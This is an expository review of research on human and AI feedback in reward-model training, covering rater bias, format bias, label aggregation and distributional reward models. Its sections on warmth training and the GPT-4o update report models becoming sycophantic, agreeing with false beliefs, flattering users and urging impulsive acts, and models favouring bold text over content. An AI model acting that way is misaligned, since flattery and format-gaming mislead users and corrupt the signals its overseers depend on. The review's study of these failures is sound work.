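In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts in model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers used hidden instructions to have the models write some answers authoritatively and others cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers also checked a subset themselves to estimate how many answers actually contained factual errors.

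| Style | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain an error, but crowdworkers marked them as wrong less than a third as often. The instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. That may explain why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers missed so many more in the assertive ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

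The same study offers more direct evidence of a halo effect than the correlations in HelpSteer2. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Length and the reader's confidence

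A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), asking 179 people to estimate the probability that a model had answered a question correctly. The model's responses were worded to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or none.

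People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still if the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, with guessing at 50%. People scored 57% with no explanation and 54% with a long one, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. The models' own internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations didn't convey.

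Explanations had a similar effect in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The wording of uncertainty also had a strong effect, which can be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people made more accurate estimates and were better at spotting wrong answers. Readers are right to take "I am sure" as evidence if the assistant uses it only when it is likely to be right. Using the same phrase for guesses, to suit a user who likes a confident tone, would remove that signal.

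### Reward models that like bold text

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it can pick up their preference for a format. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested seven automated judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open reward models. For each format, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by taking answers that used it and removing only the format. A judge unaffected by the format would choose the formatted version half the time.

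| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | Range across all seven judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 37.5–99.3% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50–93.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15% | 15–97.3% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 28.5–80.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27–87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 21–88.8% |

Most of the judges favored bold text, but they differed sharply on emojis. An assistant could therefore be cheerful or plain depending on which reward model its developer used, regardless of what its users would have chosen.

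These percentages measure how consistently a judge favours a format, not how strongly. A reward model that added a tiny bonus for bold text would choose the bold version every time if the two answers were otherwise identical. So a figure of 95.5% doesn't show that bold text can make up for a wrong dose. The researchers did see cases where bold text led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content, but individual cases don't show how common this is.

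People seem to have milder versions of some of these preferences. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of LMSYS Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 39% of the chosen answers contained lists, against 32% of the rejected ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%, compared with 43% and 17% in a dataset where GPT-4 was the judge. The answers also differed in content, so part of the difference may be that better models use more formatting.

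LLM judges can also favor longer answers more than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 usually agreed with human raters when they chose the longer answer, but much less often when they chose the shorter one.

A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* removed every example with bold text or lists from a dataset of preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. With no added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset, about 100 at most, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

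This was close to a worst case, because the added pairs all favored the same format and no examples in the rest of the data counteracted them. Real raters disagree about lists, so their choices would partly cancel out. Still, even if a developer takes care over 99% of the data, the other 1% can create a strong format preference.

The next stage of training can then amplify the preference. The researchers had a small Llama model write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the Llama model to prefer the best. The Llama model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training with the biased reward models made it use more. The researchers think this happened because adding bold text is an easier way to raise the score than improving the content.

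Removing one bias doesn't necessarily remove the others. Another team had retrained FsfairX on data designed to reduce several known biases, though not format bias specifically. The retrained model chose bold text less often (77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

### Training a model to be warm

In the experiments with people, an answer's style affected how accurately they judged it. Training a model to have a pleasing manner can also make its answers less accurate.

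Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the warm and original versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

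The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points and ranged from 4.9 for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models say the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

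The researchers tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so the models hadn't generally become less capable. Retraining alone didn't cause the gap either. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

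It is less clear that the warm tone itself was the cause. The researchers defined a warm style to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, and validation can easily turn into agreement. The experiment shows that warmth as people usually express it can make a model less accurate, but a model might still learn to be kind without agreeing with false claims.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak (trick into producing harmful output), although Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's warm models had refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the assistant stayed warm while calming disagreeable users. They report that this made the models safer, which suggests that the harm comes at least partly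 from training examples in which warmth and compliance go together. This result does not show whether the same approach would protect factual accuracy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models that date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current assistants. Developers also combine warmth training with many other kinds of training, some of which reward accuracy directly.

### The GPT-4o update

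OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

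The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

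The testers had noticed a change in manner, which turned out to affect the advice too. In an earlier statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and its account doesn't give the size of the new signal or the test results. But it does describe a decision in which OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than experts' doubts, and the experts were right.

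### What approval of a whole answer shows

None of this gives developers a reason to overrule users about tone. But when a parent gives a thumbs-up to a warm reply about the dose of a child's medicine, the rating doesn't show whether they liked the warmth, believed the dose was right, or believed it partly because of the warmth.

The rating isn't a reliable measure of style either, because errors can affect how people and LLM judges see the writing. When Wu and Aji asked only about language, experts rated the long answers with major errors about 100 points below the correct ones, and GPT-4 rated them 420 points below, though the researchers hadn't planted language mistakes in either kind. Part of this gap may be fair, since "language" included coherence and an answer about Floga isn't very coherent. A parent who found a list ugly could also give it a thumbs-up because it had the information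 they needed.

To assess both components, developers have to ask the parent about the tone and have somebody else check the dose. Adjusting scores afterwards for length and formatting can remove an average effect of style, but it can't show whether the dose in a particular answer is right.

### Credit for a clear layout

Good presentation can help readers, not just fool them. A parent in a hurry can probably find the daily maximum faster in a short list than in the middle of a paragraph, which makes the answer more useful. On this view, raters who prefer lists and reward models that score them higher are often rewarding a real benefit, and removing that preference would make assistants worse.

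This is right about layouts that do help, and a comprehension test like the earlier one with lists and paragraphs can identify them. Approval is a poor substitute for this test, because people can feel their understanding has grown more than it has. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that features of a model's explanations, such as readability and sentence length, helped predict how much users' confidence rose. This is a correlation, and the added confidence may or may not reflect learning. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people could spot wrong answers, and varied length instead of layout, so their results don't show that lists fail to help either.

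A clear layout also makes a wrong dose easier to find and follow. Layout should count in an answer's favour when it helps the parent read it, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. A reward model should therefore score an answer higher for bolding the daily maximum, but not for bolding random words. *From Lists to Emojis* compared answers with bold text to answers without it, so it can't show whether the judges distinguished helpful bolding from unhelpful bolding. Adding a third version of each answer, with the same amount of bold text in unhelpful places, would test this.

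## What should be done when raters disagree about correctness?

If six raters think an answer gives the right dose and four think it doesn't, the four may have spotted a mistake that the others missed. One side is wrong, so the developer has to estimate the truth instead of finding a label that represents everyone. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains this by the role that raters play. When raters provide evidence about a fact, as they should for a question about a dose, it makes sense to prefer the ones who know more. Raters can also have a kind of authority as representatives of the public, which depends on who they are rather than what they know. Coyne thinks that taking the majority's answer can be defensible for objective facts, using an argument from the eighteenth century.

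### When the majority is probably right

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about group decisions. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. If the group's size is kept odd to avoid ties, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

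Suppose five raters judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways for exactly three to be right, so the chance of that is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance of exactly four is 36.0%, and of all five 16.8%, so the majority has an 84% chance of being right. If each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority's chance is about 32%, which is worse than asking one person.

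The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it can't settle whether a response should use bullet points. Its independence condition is also stricter than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, ways of thinking, or even a hot room. Raters share at least the answer they are reading, which could mislead them all in the same way.

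Suppose instead that raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 30% of the time on the other fifth, where the wrong answer is more convincing. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but five raters now produce a correct majority 79% of the time instead of 84%. A thousand raters would do so only about 80% of the time, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

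Language models that stand in for raters tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them can add little accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The study counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had given it. The models' majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

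Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, but a developer who treats nine matching verdicts as near-proof will be wrong fairly often.

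### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts every rater equally, which wastes information if some raters are better than others. Suppose a dose is equally likely to be correct or wrong before anyone votes, and the raters' errors are independent. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says the dose is correct. Three others, each right 60% of the time, say it's wrong. The majority says the dose is wrong, but the probability that it's correct is about 73%.

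If the dose is correct, the chance of these four votes is 0.9 × 0.4³, or 0.0576. If it's wrong, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.0216. The lone rater's chance of being right is therefore 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.0216), or about 73%.

Developers rarely know how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this without knowing any of the right answers. They were working on errors in patient records, but the method applies to any set of labels from several people:

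1. Make a first guess at the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and estimate how often each rater gives each label. One rater might accept 30% of wrong doses but reject only 5% of correct ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, as in the example with the lone rater.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

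Dawid–Skene gives more influence to raters who usually agree with other reliable raters, and less to careless ones. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the simulated raters were adversarial. A simpler scheme that gave each rater a single weight barely beat the majority vote, because mediocre raters reached the maximum weight as easily as experts did.

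The votes in those simulations were independent, as the method assumes. Kohli tried Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting on the nine models. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. If most raters believe the same myth about a medicine, Dawid–Skene will rate them as reliable and the pharmacist who disagrees as unreliable. Including some items with known answers partly protects against this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine two language models' labels, and started its estimates from 400 examples that people had already labelled.

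### Why these methods damage taste data

Suppose five raters compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in layout. Four always choose bullets, and the fifth always chooses plain text. Dawid–Skene would estimate that the first four are always right and the fifth is always wrong. It would therefore count her votes for plain text as evidence that the bulleted answers are better, which is worse than ignoring her votes.

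In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated a less extreme version with 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held the opposite opinion on some items. As the share of those items grew, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods kept recovering the majority's opinions but got more of the minority's wrong. Their own method estimates a separate correct label for each group, and it recovered most of both groups' opinions. However, it requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it assumes that people in a group agree whenever they are paying attention. That assumption is unlikely to hold for tone or layout if the groups are demographic, given that gender explained only about 0.5% of the variation in who asked for politeness.

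Filters that remove unreliable raters can do similar damage. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets of subjective judgments, where other checks had already identified 15% and 19% of the raters as spammers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the rest. They worked best on random clicking, but most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The researchers found it safest to remove fewer than 5% of raters this way, even though the datasets contained far more spammers.

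For matters of taste, it is better to weight raters by how consistent they are with themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, because this keeps the ratings of someone who always prefers plain text.

### Flipping suspect labels

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so it can't be compared with other raters' votes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reward models to supply those votes. They were worried about low agreement in earlier projects. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labelers had agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

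The researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs, changing only the order of the training data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they had trained on the rater's choice. In one such pair, the user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the rater had chosen "That's a tough one" over an answer with several study tips.

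A reward model trained only on the lowest-scoring pairs did worse than random guessing on a separate validation set. It did much better when trained on the same pairs with their labels flipped. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels on the 500 lowest-scoring validation pairs, compared with 95.6% on the 500 highest-scoring.

This is good evidence that the method finds labels that go against the general pattern, but weaker evidence that it finds errors. The ten models learned from the same raters, so they share those raters' biases. GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set used in the analysis, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with GPT-4, which has its own biases. If most raters in a dataset like long answers, the models will probably also flag labels from people who like short ones, and flipping those labels would record the opposite of what those people wanted.

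Later work tends to treat the errors more carefully but faces the same difficulty. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each pair, whereas some earlier methods assumed one rate for all pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, well above the 25% classed as unreliable using the ten models. The two figures use different definitions of a bad label, and the 2026 paper says that preference data relies on subjective evaluation, so 38.97% is not an estimate of how often raters made factual errors.

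Researchers often test these methods by corrupting labels themselves. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs. The researchers then know which labels they swapped, but random swaps resemble accidental clicks more than shared misconceptions. A method could correct every swap and still miss a confidently worded wrong answer that most raters preferred. It therefore seems best to check labels with low scores and flip only those found to be wrong.

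### Checking instead of voting

For most factual disagreements, better evidence helps more than a better way of averaging opinions. If raters disagree about which of two programs works, somebody can run both, though the result is only as reliable as the tests. If they disagree about a dose, somebody can look it up or ask a pharmacist.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, used a mix of these checks on 624 claims, each citing a web page. A program tested whether the link worked, which needs no judgment. Six language models then decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, and a human reviewer examined all 1,248 decisions. One claim, that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum, so the claim is wrong however many models accept it.

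The six models disagreed on 378 decisions, and the reviewer decided each one. No model reliably matched the reviewer on these, with agreement ranging from 38% to 85% on relevance and from 43% to 67% on factual support. Many of the disagreements about relevance concerned pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. The instructions didn't clearly cover such pages, so clearer instructions might have prevented these disagreements. The reviewer confirmed the other 870 decisions, but may have been less inclined to look for mistakes because all six models had agreed.

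Experts who disagree can also explain their reasons to one another, and one may point out a warning that the others overlooked. But discussion makes their opinions depend on each other, so it is sensible to record each expert's judgment before the discussion. If five experts agree after hearing from a persuasive colleague, the developer shouldn't count that as five independent votes.

When no check is available, the developer can leave the pair out of training or give it less weight. The lone rater in the earlier example had a 73% chance of being right, so treating that label as certain would reward the wrong answer in about one such case in four. Raters should also be able to mark both answers as wrong, because otherwise a choice between two wrong doses will teach the reward model to favor one of them.

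### When qualified experts disagree

Asking experts doesn't always resolve the disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench physicians | Whether an AI answer met a criterion | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
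| Pathologists | Breast biopsies | 75.3% |
| Pathologists | Breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells | 48% |
| The same pathologist, twice | Biopsies with borderline abnormal cells | 53% |
| Radiologists | Scans, across specialties | About 60–70% |
| Clinicians | Major depression | Kappa of 0.28 |

The HealthBench figure is less impressive than it looks. Physicians said answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Correcting the figure for this chance agreement gives a kappa a little under 0.4. HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%.

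Reweighting the physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences in their overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and removing seven outliers' votes reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Almost all of the disagreement was specific to the case. Nearly every case had only two graders, and nobody graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement was carelessness and how much was a settled difference of opinion.

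Graders disagreed more often when information was missing. Other physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty may have added so little disagreement because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know what the treatment should be. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling in the missing details would leave most of it in place.

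Some of the remaining disagreement may not be about correctness. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree. Two doctors might agree on how much a drug lowers a patient's risk of stroke and how often it causes dizziness, but disagree about whether the benefit is worth the side effect. Once the patient knows the figures, they should have the main say in that decision.

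If experts have seen the same evidence and still disagree about a fact, the best answer usually says so, gives the main reasons on each side, and explains what would help settle it. Raters should prefer that answer to one that confidently takes either side. But an answer shouldn't treat a claim as an open question if the evidence rules it out, even if some raters believe it.

If the user has to act before anyone finds out which answer is correct, the assistant can compare the harm from each possible mistake. If two pharmacists disagree about the maximum dose of a painkiller for a child, and neither the packet nor the child's doctor can settle it, the parent should probably use the lower figure, since some extra pain is usually better than an overdose. The lower figure isn't automatically safer for an antibiotic, because too low a dose could leave an infection untreated.

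## How can a reward model represent divided taste?

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, even when people disagree about its length and can all be right about what they like. When experts disagree about a dose, by contrast, the developer still wants a single figure.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters like short answers and 40 like long ones. They compare a short, a medium and a long answer in pairs, all with the same key facts, and each rater prefers whichever is closer to their ideal. The short answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. It therefore gets the highest score, and an assistant trained on these scores will be brief with everyone.

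If we add a fourth answer that rambles for pages, the 60 rank it last. The 40 like detail, but not that much, so they rank it below the medium answer and above the short one. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Rambling | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
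| Medium | 40% | – | 60% | 100% | 67% |
| Long | 40% | 40% | – | 100% | 60% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | 0% | – | 13% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the medium answer now gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, although it is nobody's first choice and most raters prefer the short answer. The fitted scores imply that medium would beat short about 56% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time.

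### A hidden voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this result. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It proves that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, so it gives the same order as the last column of the table. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models match this ranking only approximately.

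The winner therefore depends on which other answers the developer happened to collect. The rambling answer had no chance of winning, but adding it changed which answer won. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 raters pretended that the rambling answer was their second favourite, the medium answer's average would fall to 47% and the short one would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a product might.

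The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of 20 low-income students and is a 1-point annoyance to each of 80 richer students. Including it has a net benefit of 120 points, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20. These students differ in need rather than taste, but tastes also vary in strength. For example, 40 people in a group of 100 may hate bullet points that the other 60 only mildly like.

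Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by average benefit if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved pattern for every answer. Divided taste breaks this condition, because people differ more over a joke than over a plain sentence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Even if a method could, it isn't obvious that people with stronger tastes should get their way more often, and they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

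### Soft labels

Developers often discard information about disagreement before training even begins. If seven of ten raters choose answer A, the dataset may record only that A won, a practice that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes as typical. A soft label records the 70% instead. If d is A's score minus B's, the training loss for the pair is:

loss = −0.7 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.3 × log(1 − sigmoid(d))

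The slope of this loss is sigmoid(d) − 0.7. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so sigmoid(d) = 0.7 and d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a majority label, the slope is sigmoid(d) − 1, which never reaches zero, so training keeps moving the two scores apart until something else stops it. Training on the ten votes separately gives the same optimal d as the soft label, because the ten losses add up to ten times the loss above.

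Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained small reward models on MultiPref, some with majority labels and others with soft labels. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (75.9% against 71.7%). But on a benchmark of people's preferences, they gave slightly lower accuracy (57.1% against 59.3%) and much worse probability estimates, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The model trained on soft labels scored 0.236 and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%.

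A soft label can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. If ten raters have no preference between two greetings and pick at random, while ten others are sharply divided over a joke, both votes could split five–five. The score gap that best fits the votes would then be zero in both cases.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model is meant to separate these cases by predicting the range of scores that raters would give an answer. For example, raters scoring the joke from 1 to 5 might split evenly between 1 and 5.

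The simplest version predicts a mean and a variance, which together describe a bell curve. The joke should get a mean of 3 and a wide curve, while a plain sentence that everyone finds acceptable should get a mean of 3 and a narrow one. Siththaranjan and colleagues turn the curves into a prediction about a comparison with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

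Here Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. If A's mean is one point higher and both variances are 0.25, about 92% of raters should prefer A. If both variances are 4, only about 64% should. But a bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent two camps, and it would make 3 the most likely score for the joke even though nobody gave it a 3.

A category model predicts the probability of each possible score, so it can give the joke a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5. It can represent two camps, but only as finely as the scale allows. A quantile model predicts the score that a given share of ratings fall below. For the joke, the 40th percentile would be 1 and the 60th would be 5, and the jump between them shows the gap between the camps. Wang and colleagues, who developed the diffusion reward model, point out that quantile models sometimes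 make inconsistent predictions, such as a 60th percentile below the 50th. They also argue that none of these older designs can represent several peaks, which is true of the bell curve but seems too strong for the other two.

Their own design, published in September 2026, uses a method better known from image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise to a real rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over ten steps to produce a score. Different starting noise can give a different score, and the scores from 32 repetitions make up the predicted spread. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for this spread, so about half of the joke's scores could land near 1 and half near 5.

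All of these models can still miss how people's views of different answers are connected. Suppose 60% of raters give a short answer 5 and a long one 1, while the other 40% do the reverse. A category model can predict the spread of scores for each answer perfectly. But if it treats the two scores as independent, it will predict that 48% of raters score the answers equally, when none do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids this by training several ordinary reward models and giving each a weight. One model could favour short answers with a weight of 0.6, and another could favour long answers with a weight of 0.4. The researchers add the models one at a time, training each on the gap between the raters' vote shares and the existing models' predictions. They describe the procedure as heuristic, but found that it roughly matched the vote shares in real datasets.

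### Why variance needs anchoring

Comparisons can't determine both the mean and the variance of an answer's score. If two answers have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, multiplying all these numbers by ten doesn't change any predicted preference, and neither does adding a constant to all the means. When two answers have equal means, the formula gives 50% however wide or narrow the curves are, as with the greetings and the joke.

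Fang and colleagues prove that asking two extra questions about each answer solves the problem. The questions are whether the answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one, which amounts to sorting answers into bad, normal and good.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of raters put a plain answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the figures for a joke are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 3.9. Raters like the two answers equally on average, but the joke divides them much more.

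In the experiments, though, the anchor labels came from AI models instead of people. The researchers had another reward model or an LLM judge score each answer, then set the thresholds according to how the scores were distributed. With anchors from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge, a mean-and-variance model trained on MultiPref improved from 73.2% to 80.4% on RewardBench. On the benchmark of people's preferences, it improved only from 57.7% to 58.2%, still below the 59.3% of the ordinary formula with soft labels. (A similar model trained on HelpSteer3 narrowly beat the ordinary formula on that benchmark, by 61.4% to 60.9%.)

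The large gain on RewardBench may come partly from the judge's knowledge of which answers are good. A single verdict from an AI judge also contains no direct information about how people would disagree. Asking several raters the two threshold questions about the same answer would be a better way to measure divided taste.

### Can these models find divided pairs?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify which pairs of answers had divided raters. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, setting aside 500 pairs from each dataset for testing. They also tested two larger reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

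The mean-and-variance model learned from how strongly raters preferred an answer, not just which one they chose. It treated a difference of less than half a point between two answers' scores as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These cut-offs fix the scale, much as anchors do. They also help the model distinguish indifference, as with the greetings, from divided taste, as with the joke. Suppose the average difference is zero in both cases. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 3, the model predicts that 13% will call a tie and 31% will have a significant preference in each direction.

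The researchers measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen divided pair a higher score for divisiveness than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For models that give each answer a single score, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of division. Accuracy in the table is how often a model ranked the answer that a rater chose above the other.

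| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, one score | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, one score | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
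| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five categories | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

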